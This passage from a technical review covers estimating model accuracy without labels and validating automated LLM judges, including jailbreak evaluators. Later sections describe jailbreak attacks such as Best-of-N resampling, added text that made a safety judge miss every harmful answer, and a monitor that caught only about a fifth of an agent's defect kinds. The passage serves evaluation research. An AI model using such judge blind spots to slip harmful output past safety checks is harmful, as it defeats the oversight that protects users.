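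The combined estimate relies on the strong assumption that the model is wrong on every input beyond the distance limit. Guérin and colleagues' classifier was still right on 80% of photographs at twice their normal brightness. If all the brightened photographs lay beyond the limit, the combined estimate would be 0%. Such an underestimate is most likely for a very robust model, because it stays accurate on inputs that look unlike its training data.

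The check can also pass inputs that should fail. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment had almost the same features as the cats in the training data, so every dog that the network confidently called a cat would count as a correct answer.

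## Benchmark tests of accuracy estimators and the shifts that break them

Researchers can check how often the assumptions behind accuracy estimators hold by testing the estimators on labeled datasets. Yu and colleagues found that earlier tests relied mostly on a few kinds of shift, especially artificially corrupted images, so they built ODP-Bench, which covers 29 shifted datasets, 1,444 trained models and ten estimators. Its shifts include blur and noise, as well as new styles, backgrounds, hospitals, camera locations and groups of people.

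On each dataset they ranked a pool of models by the estimator's output and again by true accuracy, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. An estimator that ranks five models but swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth scores 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Yu and colleagues call an estimator effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. The table gives the correlations of three estimators on nine of the datasets, and how many of the ten estimators were effective on each.

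| Dataset | What changes | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement | Transport | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.844 | 9 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.498 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.796 | 2 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.190 | 0 |
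| TerraInc | Camera location | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.122 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | Background of one kind of bird | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.960 | 1 |
| CelebA | Sex of people with blond hair | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.922 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Group of patients | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | 1 |

Across all 29 datasets, agreement was effective on 20, average thresholded confidence on 19 and the thresholded version of transport on 18. Neighbourhood invariance was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets. These four methods use quite different information, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which approach is most promising.

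Negative correlations are more worrying than those near zero. An estimator with a correlation near zero is useless for choosing a model, but one with a correlation of −0.960 ranks the models almost exactly in reverse, so a buyer who trusted it would pick one of the worst.

The size of the shift doesn't explain the pattern. The backgrounds in NICO++ vary widely, yet nine estimators work there. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the backgrounds mostly change the inputs and not the relation between input and label. On two sets of corrupted images, though, neighbourhood invariance got worse as the corruption became more severe.

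### What a high rank correlation leaves open

ODP-Bench tests only how well an estimator's scores correlate with accuracy across models. An estimator that put every model's accuracy 25 points too high would still get a perfect correlation, so a hospital can't learn from these correlations whether the model it already has is accurate enough on new scans.

The results for agreement suggest that ranking models is also easier than estimating their accuracy. In theory, disagreement equals error only if the group of networks is calibrated on the target data. Yu and colleagues found much worse calibration on RxRx1, a set of cell images from different laboratory batches, than on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Yet agreement ranked models better on RxRx1 (0.979, against 0.926 on ImageNet-R), so poor calibration can make accuracy estimates wrong without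 disrupting the ranking.

The benchmark may understate how well difference of confidences works. The method was effective on only five datasets and scored −0.738 on RxRx1, where average thresholded confidence scored 0.983. But Yu and colleagues describe its score as the change in mean confidence alone, whereas the full estimate subtracts the drop in confidence from source accuracy. If one model has 95% source accuracy and its confidence falls by ten points, and another has 70% source accuracy and its confidence falls by five, the full estimates are 85% and 65%, but the change alone ranks the second model higher.

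The published averages also understate the gap between easy and hard shifts, because they include an estimator called meta-distribution energy. Yu and colleagues sort the datasets by the mean correlation of all ten estimators, and this one has a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets. An evaluator who knew this could reverse its ranking, which would make it effective on five datasets but wrong on the six where its correlation is not negative, including CheXpert. Leaving it out raises the average on CIFAR-10-C from 0.746 to 0.921 and lowers the average on CheXpert from −0.248 to −0.335.

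Yu and colleagues had good reason to choose rank correlation over R², the share of variation explained by a straight line. On photographs of household and office objects, an estimator called MaNo, which uses another norm of the prediction matrix, had an R² of 0.912 but a rank correlation of only 0.475. A few models with accuracy below 40% lay far from the rest, and a line through two such groups can fit well even if the estimator ranks models within the larger group poorly. R² also doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. For meta-distribution energy on the paintings in PACS, R² was 0.881, while the rank correlation was −0.911.

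One weakness of rank correlation is that it gives the bottom of the pool as much weight as the top. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified, MaNo ranked most models inaccurately, but about 82% of the models it placed in the top tenth belonged there. That might satisfy a buyer looking for one good model.

The correlations also differ in how much independent evidence supports them. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, the pool is 30 models, which combine two network designs, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds. If seeds matter less than design and pretraining, the effective number of models is closer to six than 30. The CelebA target set has only 180 photographs, so an accuracy estimate of 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Such noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero, however, so it is unlikely to explain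 values such as −0.922.

How well an estimator works can also depend on how developers trained the models, which a buyer often doesn't know. MaNo's correlation on PACS was 0.489 after ordinary training and 0.788 after training with RSC, a method meant to make networks robust to shifts. Average thresholded confidence worked better on PACS with models pretrained without class labels, while agreement worked best with models pretrained on labelled images.

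### Confident errors from a spurious correlation

The three hardest datasets in the benchmark all contain a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the source data but has nothing to do with what the label means. In the CelebA training data, for example, most people with blond hair are women and most men have dark hair, so a model can do well at recognising blond hair partly by recognising women. The target data contain only blond men. Yu and colleagues observe that ordinarily trained models tend to label these men as not blond, with high confidence, and suggest that this kind of overconfidence explains why the estimators fail.

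Relying on sex as a shortcut for hair color could make a ranking of models by mean confidence wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models classify blond men. The first relies moderately on sex. It labels 60% of the men as not blond, with confidence 0.90, and the other 40% as blond, with confidence 0.70, so its accuracy is 40% and its mean confidence is 0.82. The second relies on sex more heavily. It labels 90% of the men as not blond, with confidence 0.97, and the rest as blond, with confidence 0.70, so its accuracy is 10% and its mean confidence is 0.94. The less accurate model ranks higher because the shortcut causes both its errors and its confidence.

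Agreement between networks does little to detect this failure, because networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. A distance check would help only if blond men lay far from the training data in the network's features, but those data already include many men and many people with blond hair.

Transport fails on these datasets for a different reason, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge: it assumes that class frequencies barely change. Each of the three target sets is a single group with a single correct label, namely waterbirds photographed on land, blond men, and women who are ill. Suppose 15% of the source photographs show blond hair. The method must then label 15% of the target photographs as blond, although all of them are. If a model confidently calls a share a of the men blond, its estimated accuracy is

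1 − |a − 0.15|

A model that is correct on 40% of the men gets an accuracy estimate of 75%, while one that is correct on 80% gets 35%. Above 15% accuracy, each percentage point gained lowers the estimate by one point. This is enough to produce a nearly perfect reversal without any overconfidence.

Yu and colleagues split PACS into its seven categories and tested five estimators on each, to separate the effect of the spurious correlation from that of having a single class. Each of these target sets also contains only one class, but has no strong spurious correlation between that class and another attribute. The failure did not appear on these sets, where average thresholded confidence scored between 0.737 and 0.878 and agreement between 0.677 and 0.916. MaNo scored below 0.7 on every category, but it had also done poorly on PACS as a whole. Yu and colleagues left out transport, which needs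 a mixture of classes.

The comparison suggests that spurious correlation is the main reason estimators based on confidence and agreement fail, but it isn't conclusive, because PACS and CelebA also differ in their images, number of classes and kind of shift. One could test this more cleanly by varying only the strength of the correlation in one dataset to see when the estimators begin to fail.

### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

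A spurious correlation can also make a simpler proxy, the model's accuracy on source data, unreliable. Miller and colleagues found that target accuracy often rises linearly with source accuracy, which would make source accuracy a good guide for choosing between models. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested this on 172 pairs of source and target datasets with more than 31,000 networks. Some pairs showed this linear rise. In others, models with almost the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies, every model failed on the target data, or the two accuracies showed no clear relationship. The researchers never saw target accuracy fall as source accuracy rose, and concluded that maximising source accuracy was still a good strategy.

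Nothing in principle rules out a falling line. Suppose that in tissue images the shape of the cells gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time at every hospital, while the colour of the stain gives it 95% of the time at the source hospital and 30% at the target. A model that follows the stain on a randomly chosen share s of the images, and the cells on the rest, has these accuracies:

accuracy on P = 0.80 + 0.15s

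accuracy on Q = 0.80 − 0.50s

When s increases from 0.2 to 0.6, the model's accuracy rises from 83% to 89% on images from the source hospital but falls from 70% to 50% on images from the target hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such cases in real data and gave a reason why earlier studies could miss them. They began with ten networks that the creators of Camelyon17 had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They then trained more classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another, to cover a wider range of behaviour.

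Within nearly all of the ten networks, classifiers with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. This trend was much clearer with the more varied classifiers, which also showed that accuracy at the new hospital first rose with source accuracy and then fell.

When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, the downward trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for Camelyon17. The trend existed within each network, but differences between networks hid it in the combined plot.

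The practical importance of this is less clear. The ordinary classifiers on Camelyon17 covered only a narrow range of source accuracy, and for some networks the trend is visible only in an enlarged plot. Few developers would deploy the deliberately varied classifiers. But Teney and colleagues also used standard training methods on five other datasets and found inverse relations, to different extents, in four. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers from different years, source and target accuracy usually peaked at different stages of training. Developers who stop training when source accuracy peaks, as many do, would therefore usually miss the highest target accuracy on such data.

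Wrong training labels can also reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the object to recognise. For some models, they corrupted each training label with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had fitted every corrupted label, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relation was positive for models trained on clean labels, and weaker but still positive for those that had not fitted all the corrupted labels, for example because training stopped early. Neither the spurious correlation alone nor the label noise was therefore enough to reverse the relation.

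Their explanation is that no useful feature can account for a wrong label, so a model that memorises it has to put weight on nuisance features. This can do little harm on source data but a lot when those features change. For a linear classifier, they prove that a shift makes the classifier reject an input it had placed in the positive class with probability at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

Γ = m · (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

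Here m is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on them, γ measures how far the shift pushes against those weights on average, σ bounds the random variation in the shift, and C is the largest score the classifier gives to any input before the shift. The result requires C to be at most τγm.

Small weights on many nuisance features can together make an error almost certain, even when each weight is harmless alone. With weights of 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the probability of error is at least 12% for 25 nuisance features, at least 89% for 50, and above 99.9% for 100.

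In a linear simulation, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets always raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy when some labels were wrong. Target accuracy fell because, at a fixed error rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

On Camelyon17, agreement ranked the models in ODP-Bench in roughly the wrong order. But an evaluator who first checked the fit of the agreement line, as Baek and colleagues did, would have rejected the estimate. ODP-Bench reports a correlation for agreement on every dataset, so it doesn't measure how well the method performs when evaluators use it only on datasets that pass this check.

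### A detector at sea

ODP-Bench reports only rankings, so it can't show how large the estimates' errors are. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures these errors for networks that detect ships and buoys in radar echoes. Waves also reflect radar, and these reflections, called sea clutter, change with the weather. Zang and colleagues used 71 recordings from the coast of Yantai in China, made over three days in calm and rough water. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated the error of each on the other 70.

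The table shows how far the estimates were off on average, in percentage points. These differences were averaged within bands of true error rate, and each band was then given equal weight so that the many recordings on which a detector did well would not dominate the average over the few on which it failed. The five-class task also requires the detector to name the type of target.

| Estimator | Target or no target | Five classes |
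|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based estimates understated the error, most of all on the recordings where the detector did worst and an operator would most need a warning.

Zang and colleagues trace this to the gap between how often the detector predicts each class and how often the class occurs. Suppose 10% of the cells on the radar screen contain a target, but in rough water the detector reports one in 60% of them, with a confidence of 0.98 throughout. Mean confidence implies an error rate of 2%. But at least half of the outputs must be wrong, because the predicted and true shares differ by 50 points. Transport must relabel that half as clutter, counting each as 0.98 of an error, and so estimates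 an error rate of 50%. Zang and colleagues prove that, if the class frequencies stay fixed, the transport estimate of error is always at least half of the gap.

Zang and colleagues' method gives the same number as confidence optimal transport, since the largest difference between a vector of class probabilities and the label for class k is 1 − pₖ. The estimator that ranked models backwards on Waterbirds was therefore far more accurate than the alternatives on radar. The results differ because of class frequencies, which Zang and colleagues assume change little between training and use. They vary the sea and the detector's bias but not how common real targets are, so their experiment doesn't test the change that makes transport estimates inaccurate.

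They also concede that transport can miss errors that leave the class proportions unchanged. If ships and buoys are equally common, a detector that confidently labels every buoy a ship and every ship a buoy still gets the totals right, so transport misses the errors.

### Population changes mixed with data faults

Real deployments can change in several ways at once. Leest and colleagues used a music-streaming example to show that importance weighting fails after a database fault and optimal transport fails after a change in the customers. In the rest of their study, they tried to estimate performance by reproducing both changes on older records with known outcomes.

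Suppose an evaluator learns from a log that customers' ages are missing from 60% of current records. The evaluator deletes the age from 60% of the earlier labelled records and fills each gap with the live system's default value. The evaluator then reweights the labelled records so that features the fault did not affect, such as country, have the same distribution as in current records. Finally, the evaluator runs the model on the altered records and compares its predictions with the known outcomes.

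The tests used 15 real datasets with simulated faults. When data were missing in the streaming case, reproducing both the population change and the fault gave an average error of 0.068 in the estimated F1 score. The error was 0.095 when only the population change was reproduced, 0.102 when only the fault was, and 0.112 when nothing was assumed to have changed. When the activity records were out of date, reproducing both changes gave an error of 0.085, compared with 0.114 for assuming no change and 0.170 for importance weighting on all the recorded features. The combined method usually did best, but for a model of loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change was slightly better (0.029 against 0.034).

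In most of these tests the method received a complete list of the faults, which engineers seldom have in practice. When four faults occurred together and only some were on the list, the errors grew as the list got shorter.

In a simulation of 12 weeks of monitoring, the estimate did not show a sharp fall in the streaming model's performance in the eighth week. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults and coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate. The true figures would not have been available for 37 days. The size of a fault was also a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In the sixth week, lookups of customer profiles failed for a large share of records, but repairing them would have helped little. Correcting a wrong table of payment types would have helped most.

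### Which failures unlabelled data can reveal

The last column of the table describes how the proxy fails, which is harder to see than the shift. "Too high" and "too low" refer to the accuracy estimate.

| Shift | Proxy affected | Direction of error | Could unlabelled data reveal the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spurious correlation breaks | Confidence, agreement | Usually too high; can reverse rankings | Rarely. Group records may show that a group has grown, but not that the model fails on it |
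| Class frequencies change | Transport | Too low if the model follows the change correctly; can reverse rankings | Partly. Predicted frequencies move, but a biased model produces the same sign |
| The model starts to favour one class | Confidence | Too high | Yes, if the evaluator knows the true class frequencies |
| The model swaps classes in equal numbers | Transport, confidence | Too high if the model is confident | No, if it stays confident |
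| A feature that helps on source data misleads on target data | Source accuracy | Too high; can reverse rankings | Sometimes, through a poor fit of the agreement line |
| Nuisance features change after the model has memorised wrong labels | Source accuracy | Too high; can reverse rankings | Not from target data. An audit of the source labels could expose the risk |
| A data fault resembles a population change | Importance weighting | Either | Often, through pipeline records or an excess of default values |
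| A population change resembles a data fault | Transport between old and new records | Either | Partly, if pipeline records rule out a fault |
| The correct label for the same input changes | All of the above | Either | No |

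## Evidence from language models: automated judges and agreement between models

Researchers developed most of the estimators described so far for models that choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model usually answers in free text, which a computer can't reliably match against a stored label because a correct answer can take many forms. "One gram of paracetamol up to four times a day" and "no more than four grams of paracetamol daily, in one-gram doses" give the same advice. People can see this, but a safety evaluation may include thousands of answers, so evaluators often use an automated judge. This is a second language model that reads the question and the answer and decides whether the answer passes.

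Simple text searches are a poor substitute. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tried using one to find unsafe answers, but the search labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A language-model judge did much better. On 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, its agreement with a human annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

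One way to validate a judge is to have people label a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts, then compare their labels with those verdicts. The comparison gives the judge's sensitivity (Se), the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity (Sp), the share of bad answers it fails. Human labels contain errors too, so some disagreements may be the annotator's fault.

### How judge errors change a pass rate

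If a system's true pass rate is p, then

observed pass rate = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

The first term counts good answers that the judge passes, and the second counts bad answers that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. A system with a true pass rate of 20% would appear to pass 42% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 90% would appear to pass 84%. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true pass rate of 75%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same formula applies when a judge chooses the better of two answers, with the win rate in place of the pass rate.

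When a judge looks for defects, p is the defect rate and sensitivity is the share of defects it finds. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring a deployed transaction agent caught only about 18% to 22% of the kinds of defect that people identified. If it flagged 10% of the agent's outputs and its specificity were between 0.95 and 1, the formula would give a true defect rate of 29% to 56%. If the judge flagged nothing, that would not show that the agent was safe, because the judge may never detect the kinds of defect that occur.

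### When a better system looks worse

Evaluators often care more about the difference between two systems than about either pass rate. If the judge is equally accurate on both, then

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) · (p₁ − p₀)

where p₀ is the old system's true pass rate and p₁ the new one's. The judge makes the difference look smaller but keeps its direction, provided that Se + Sp is greater than 1.

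It is more dangerous when the judge's accuracy differs between the two systems. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) considers a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old system. The new system is better by two percentage points, but the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on its answers, perhaps because they are written in a different style.

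| | True pass rate | Judge's sensitivity | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 63% | 0.90 | 58.55% |
| New system, judge equally accurate | 65% | 0.90 | 60.25% |
| New system, judge less sensitive | 65% | 0.87 | 58.30% |

With equal accuracy, the gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. With the lower sensitivity it appears as a loss of 0.25. The general formula adds two terms to the earlier one:

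observed difference = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) · (p₁ − p₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀) · p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) · (1 − p₁)

Here the first term is 1.7 points and the second is −0.03 × 65 = −1.95 points. The third is zero because both systems have the same specificity. Any sensitivity gap above about 2.6 points would reverse the sign.

Adding test items makes the wrong conclusion more likely. With 1,000 separate items for each system, sampling noise is large, and the judge's scores would show a loss in about 55% of evaluations. With 100,000 items each, they would show a loss in about 87%.

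If an evaluator knows only that each of the judge's rates may differ by up to three points between the systems, an observed loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true change from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. Narrowing that range requires human labels on answers from both systems, because labels from the old system alone can't show how the judge scores the new system's answers.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, call such a mistake a rank reversal and suggest assessing an evaluation method by how likely it is to cause one. Biased judges can also make equally good systems appear different. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated several kinds of bias and found that standard significance tests on raw judge scores gave false positives more often than the intended 5% of the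 time. When the tests were corrected with human labels, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

### Measured error on harmful answers

Many validation studies concern jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The first has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. The second has 330 answers from a single model, which are more ambiguous because the set's creators left out explicit refusals.

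The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successful. The team that built JADES also built the first set, which might favour JADES, but it was the best judge on the second set too.

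Agreement can look good simply because few jailbreaks succeed. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with people 85.5% of the time. Calling every jailbreak a failure would have agreed 78% of the time, because only 73 of the 330 succeeded. The published rates imply that the judge flagged 85 answers, 55 correctly and 30 wrongly, and missed 18 successful jailbreaks. These errors partly cancelled, so it estimated the attack success rate at 26%, against a true rate of 22%. The judge was therefore better at estimating the overall rate than at identifying individual harmful answers.

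Two other studies obtained much worse results. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 answers, half harmful, and then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on answers from four models under five kinds of attack, with 6,642 human labels. All three studies included the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful answers, so its results show how much measured accuracy depends on the test set.

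| Study | Answers | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mu | 400 answers, including refusals | 88.3% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 answers, half harmful | 83% |
| Eiras and colleagues | The same 100, rewritten as stories | 75% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Direct requests to Gemma-27B | 58% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B | 45% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected answers. It labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, then balanced the harmful and harmless ones. This removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are plain refusals, and a judge classifies all of them correctly but only 55 of the other 100. Its accuracy is 95.5% on the full set and 55% on the other 100. The paper's near-chance results are therefore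 not estimates of accuracy on ordinary test sets.

They still matter for attack research, where the reported success rate is the share of attempts that a judge flags. By the researchers' counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the other way round, but also reports that the most harmless ratings were the most common.)

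Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a harmful answer. The human labellers in that study counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Some automated judges count an answer as harmful only if its information is useful, so their labels would sometimes differ from the human ones even if they applied their own criteria perfectly.

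### New styles, new attacks and new models

A judge's error rates often change with the answers it labels. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote answers as stories, a human annotator gave them the same labels as before, but the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. The miss rate of another judge, WildGuard, rose from 2% to 12%, while that of LLaMA Guard fell slightly. The test had only 50 harmful answers, so the smaller changes reflect just a few answers each. Text that the researchers added to fool the judges had a larger effect, and made WildGuard miss every harmful answer.

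Suppose that two models each give harmful answers 30% of the time, one in plain prose and the other in stories. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, the HarmBench classifier would label 42% of the first model's answers harmful and 29% of the second's. The second model would appear safer by 13 percentage points, even though both give harmful answers equally often.

An automated judge can also mistake careful refusals for unsafe answers. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checked its judge against human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. At these error rates, if 2% of a model's answers were unsafe, the judge would flag about 15% of them all.

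The researchers conclude that the judge, if anything, understates their method's benefit. This holds if the judge has the same false-alarm rate with and without the method. If the unmodified model gave more of these explained refusals than the modified one, the judge would overstate the benefit.

Attacks that make many attempts can exploit a judge's rare false alarms. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slight variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 harmless answers and over 99.9% after 10,000. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks by the judge's labels, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people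 had confirmed.

A judge's performance also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges handle explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge validated on violent content may therefore judge financial advice poorly.

Stronger judges reduce these problems but don't remove them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had eight language models choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order of the answers swapped. The weakest model changed its verdict 32% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest, still changed its verdict 14.7% of the time, and each change means one of its two verdicts was wrong.

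For recent models that rarely comply with harmful requests, even a careful validation may provide little evidence of how often the judge misses harmful answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its evaluator on 600 jailbreak attempts. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the evaluator had labeled half of them successes and half failures. The other 200 were random samples of 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which seldom complied. If 2% of a model's answers were harmful, a sample of 100 would contain about two, far too few to estimate the share of harmful answers the evaluator catches. The researchers also had people relabel every case in which the evaluator and the first human label disagreed. This corrects some human mistakes, but it can only raise the measured agreement, because nobody rechecked the cases where the two agreed, including any that both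 got wrong.

### Shared errors between models

Taking a majority vote among several judges corrects fewer mistakes when the judges' errors are correlated. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority verdict would be right 94% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* instead models each item as having its own difficulty, so that judges tend to fail on the same items. In that model, with a correlation of 0.5 between the judges' errors, the majority would be right only 82% of the time.

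Judges' errors overlap heavily in practice. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges got wrong. Some of those answers may have had wrong human labels, which would make the overlap look larger than it is. The researchers also found types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't prove that they are accurate, although opposite yes-or-no verdicts do prove that one judge is wrong.

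Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

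When models make the same errors, their agreement rate overstates their accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, with both right on 50% and both wrong on 30%. If they chose randomly among the wrong options when both were wrong, they would agree on 50% + 1/3 × 30% = 60% of questions, which equals their accuracy. If they instead chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, they would agree on 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 68% of all questions, 8 percentage points above their accuracy.

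The same problem arises when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. Kim and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same company, because the judge made some of the same mistakes and marked them correct. It lowered the apparent accuracy of stronger models, because the judge rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong. They recommend checking each pair of judge and model against correct labels.

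In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes alone could not show which one.

Shared errors are harder to interpret when the outcome is partly unpredictable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of that correlation would remain even for excellent forecasters, because an event that nobody could foresee makes them all wrong in the same direction.

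### Agreement lines for fine-tuned language models

Agreement-on-the-line is less affected by shared errors because it uses the change in agreement between source and target data. But it still needs models whose errors differ enough on the target data. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether foundation models meet this condition. Developers train these models on very large general datasets and then adapt them to a task, often with little further training. Adapted copies of one model might make the same mistakes as each other on new data. Their agreement would then fall less than their accuracy, and the line would overestimate target accuracy.

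The researchers made copies of a model differ by starting the last layer from different random values, shuffling the training data, or training on different subsets of it. Only the random last layers reliably gave matching agreement and accuracy lines. For GPT-2 or OPT models answering questions about Reddit posts after training on Wikipedia passages, the estimate's average error was 3.5% with random last layers, 9.6% with shuffled data and 13.9% with different subsets. These errors are relative to the true score, so a 5% error on a true score of 60 is three points.

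Saxena and colleagues then combined copies of GPT, OPT and Llama models and compared the method with other estimators. The first four rows of the table cover question answering, in which the model selects a passage from a text, and the last two cover classifying pairs of sentences by how they relate.

| Target data | Agreement line | Plain agreement | Average thresholded confidence | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences |
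|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 3.6% | 26.6% | 19.1% | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| New York Times articles | 1.6% | 23.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| New Wikipedia articles | 6.3% | 25.2% | 5.2% | 26.0% | 7.5% |
| Sentence pairs from new genres | 0.6% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Sentence pairs from SNLI | 2.9% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 8.4% |

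The line was clearly best on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and close to the best elsewhere. Plain agreement, which uses the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate, was poor for question answering but fine for sentence pairs.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers left out datasets on which the agreement line fitted poorly, as an evaluator using the method should. Baek and colleagues did not claim that their method works for every shift, and it was unreliable when Saxena and colleagues used pretrained models without adapting them to the task, which is how many people now use language models. They did not test long free-text answers, where automated judges are most common.

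### Repeated answers and stated confidence

An evaluator with access to only one language model can ask it the same question several times and measure how often its answers match. This measure has the same weakness as agreement between models, because a model with a firm misconception could give the same wrong answer every time. Samples from one model also share its training and design, so they are less likely to expose such a misconception than answers from a different model. With free text, the evaluator must also decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, and using a judge for this adds the judge's own errors.

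The evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is and average the replies. Like mean confidence, this estimate depends on how well the model is calibrated on the target data. Saxena and colleagues' mean-confidence estimates, which used the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, were off by 26% to 35% on question answering. Confidence the model states in words may be better or worse calibrated than those probabilities.

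## Evidence from clinical, driving and aviation systems

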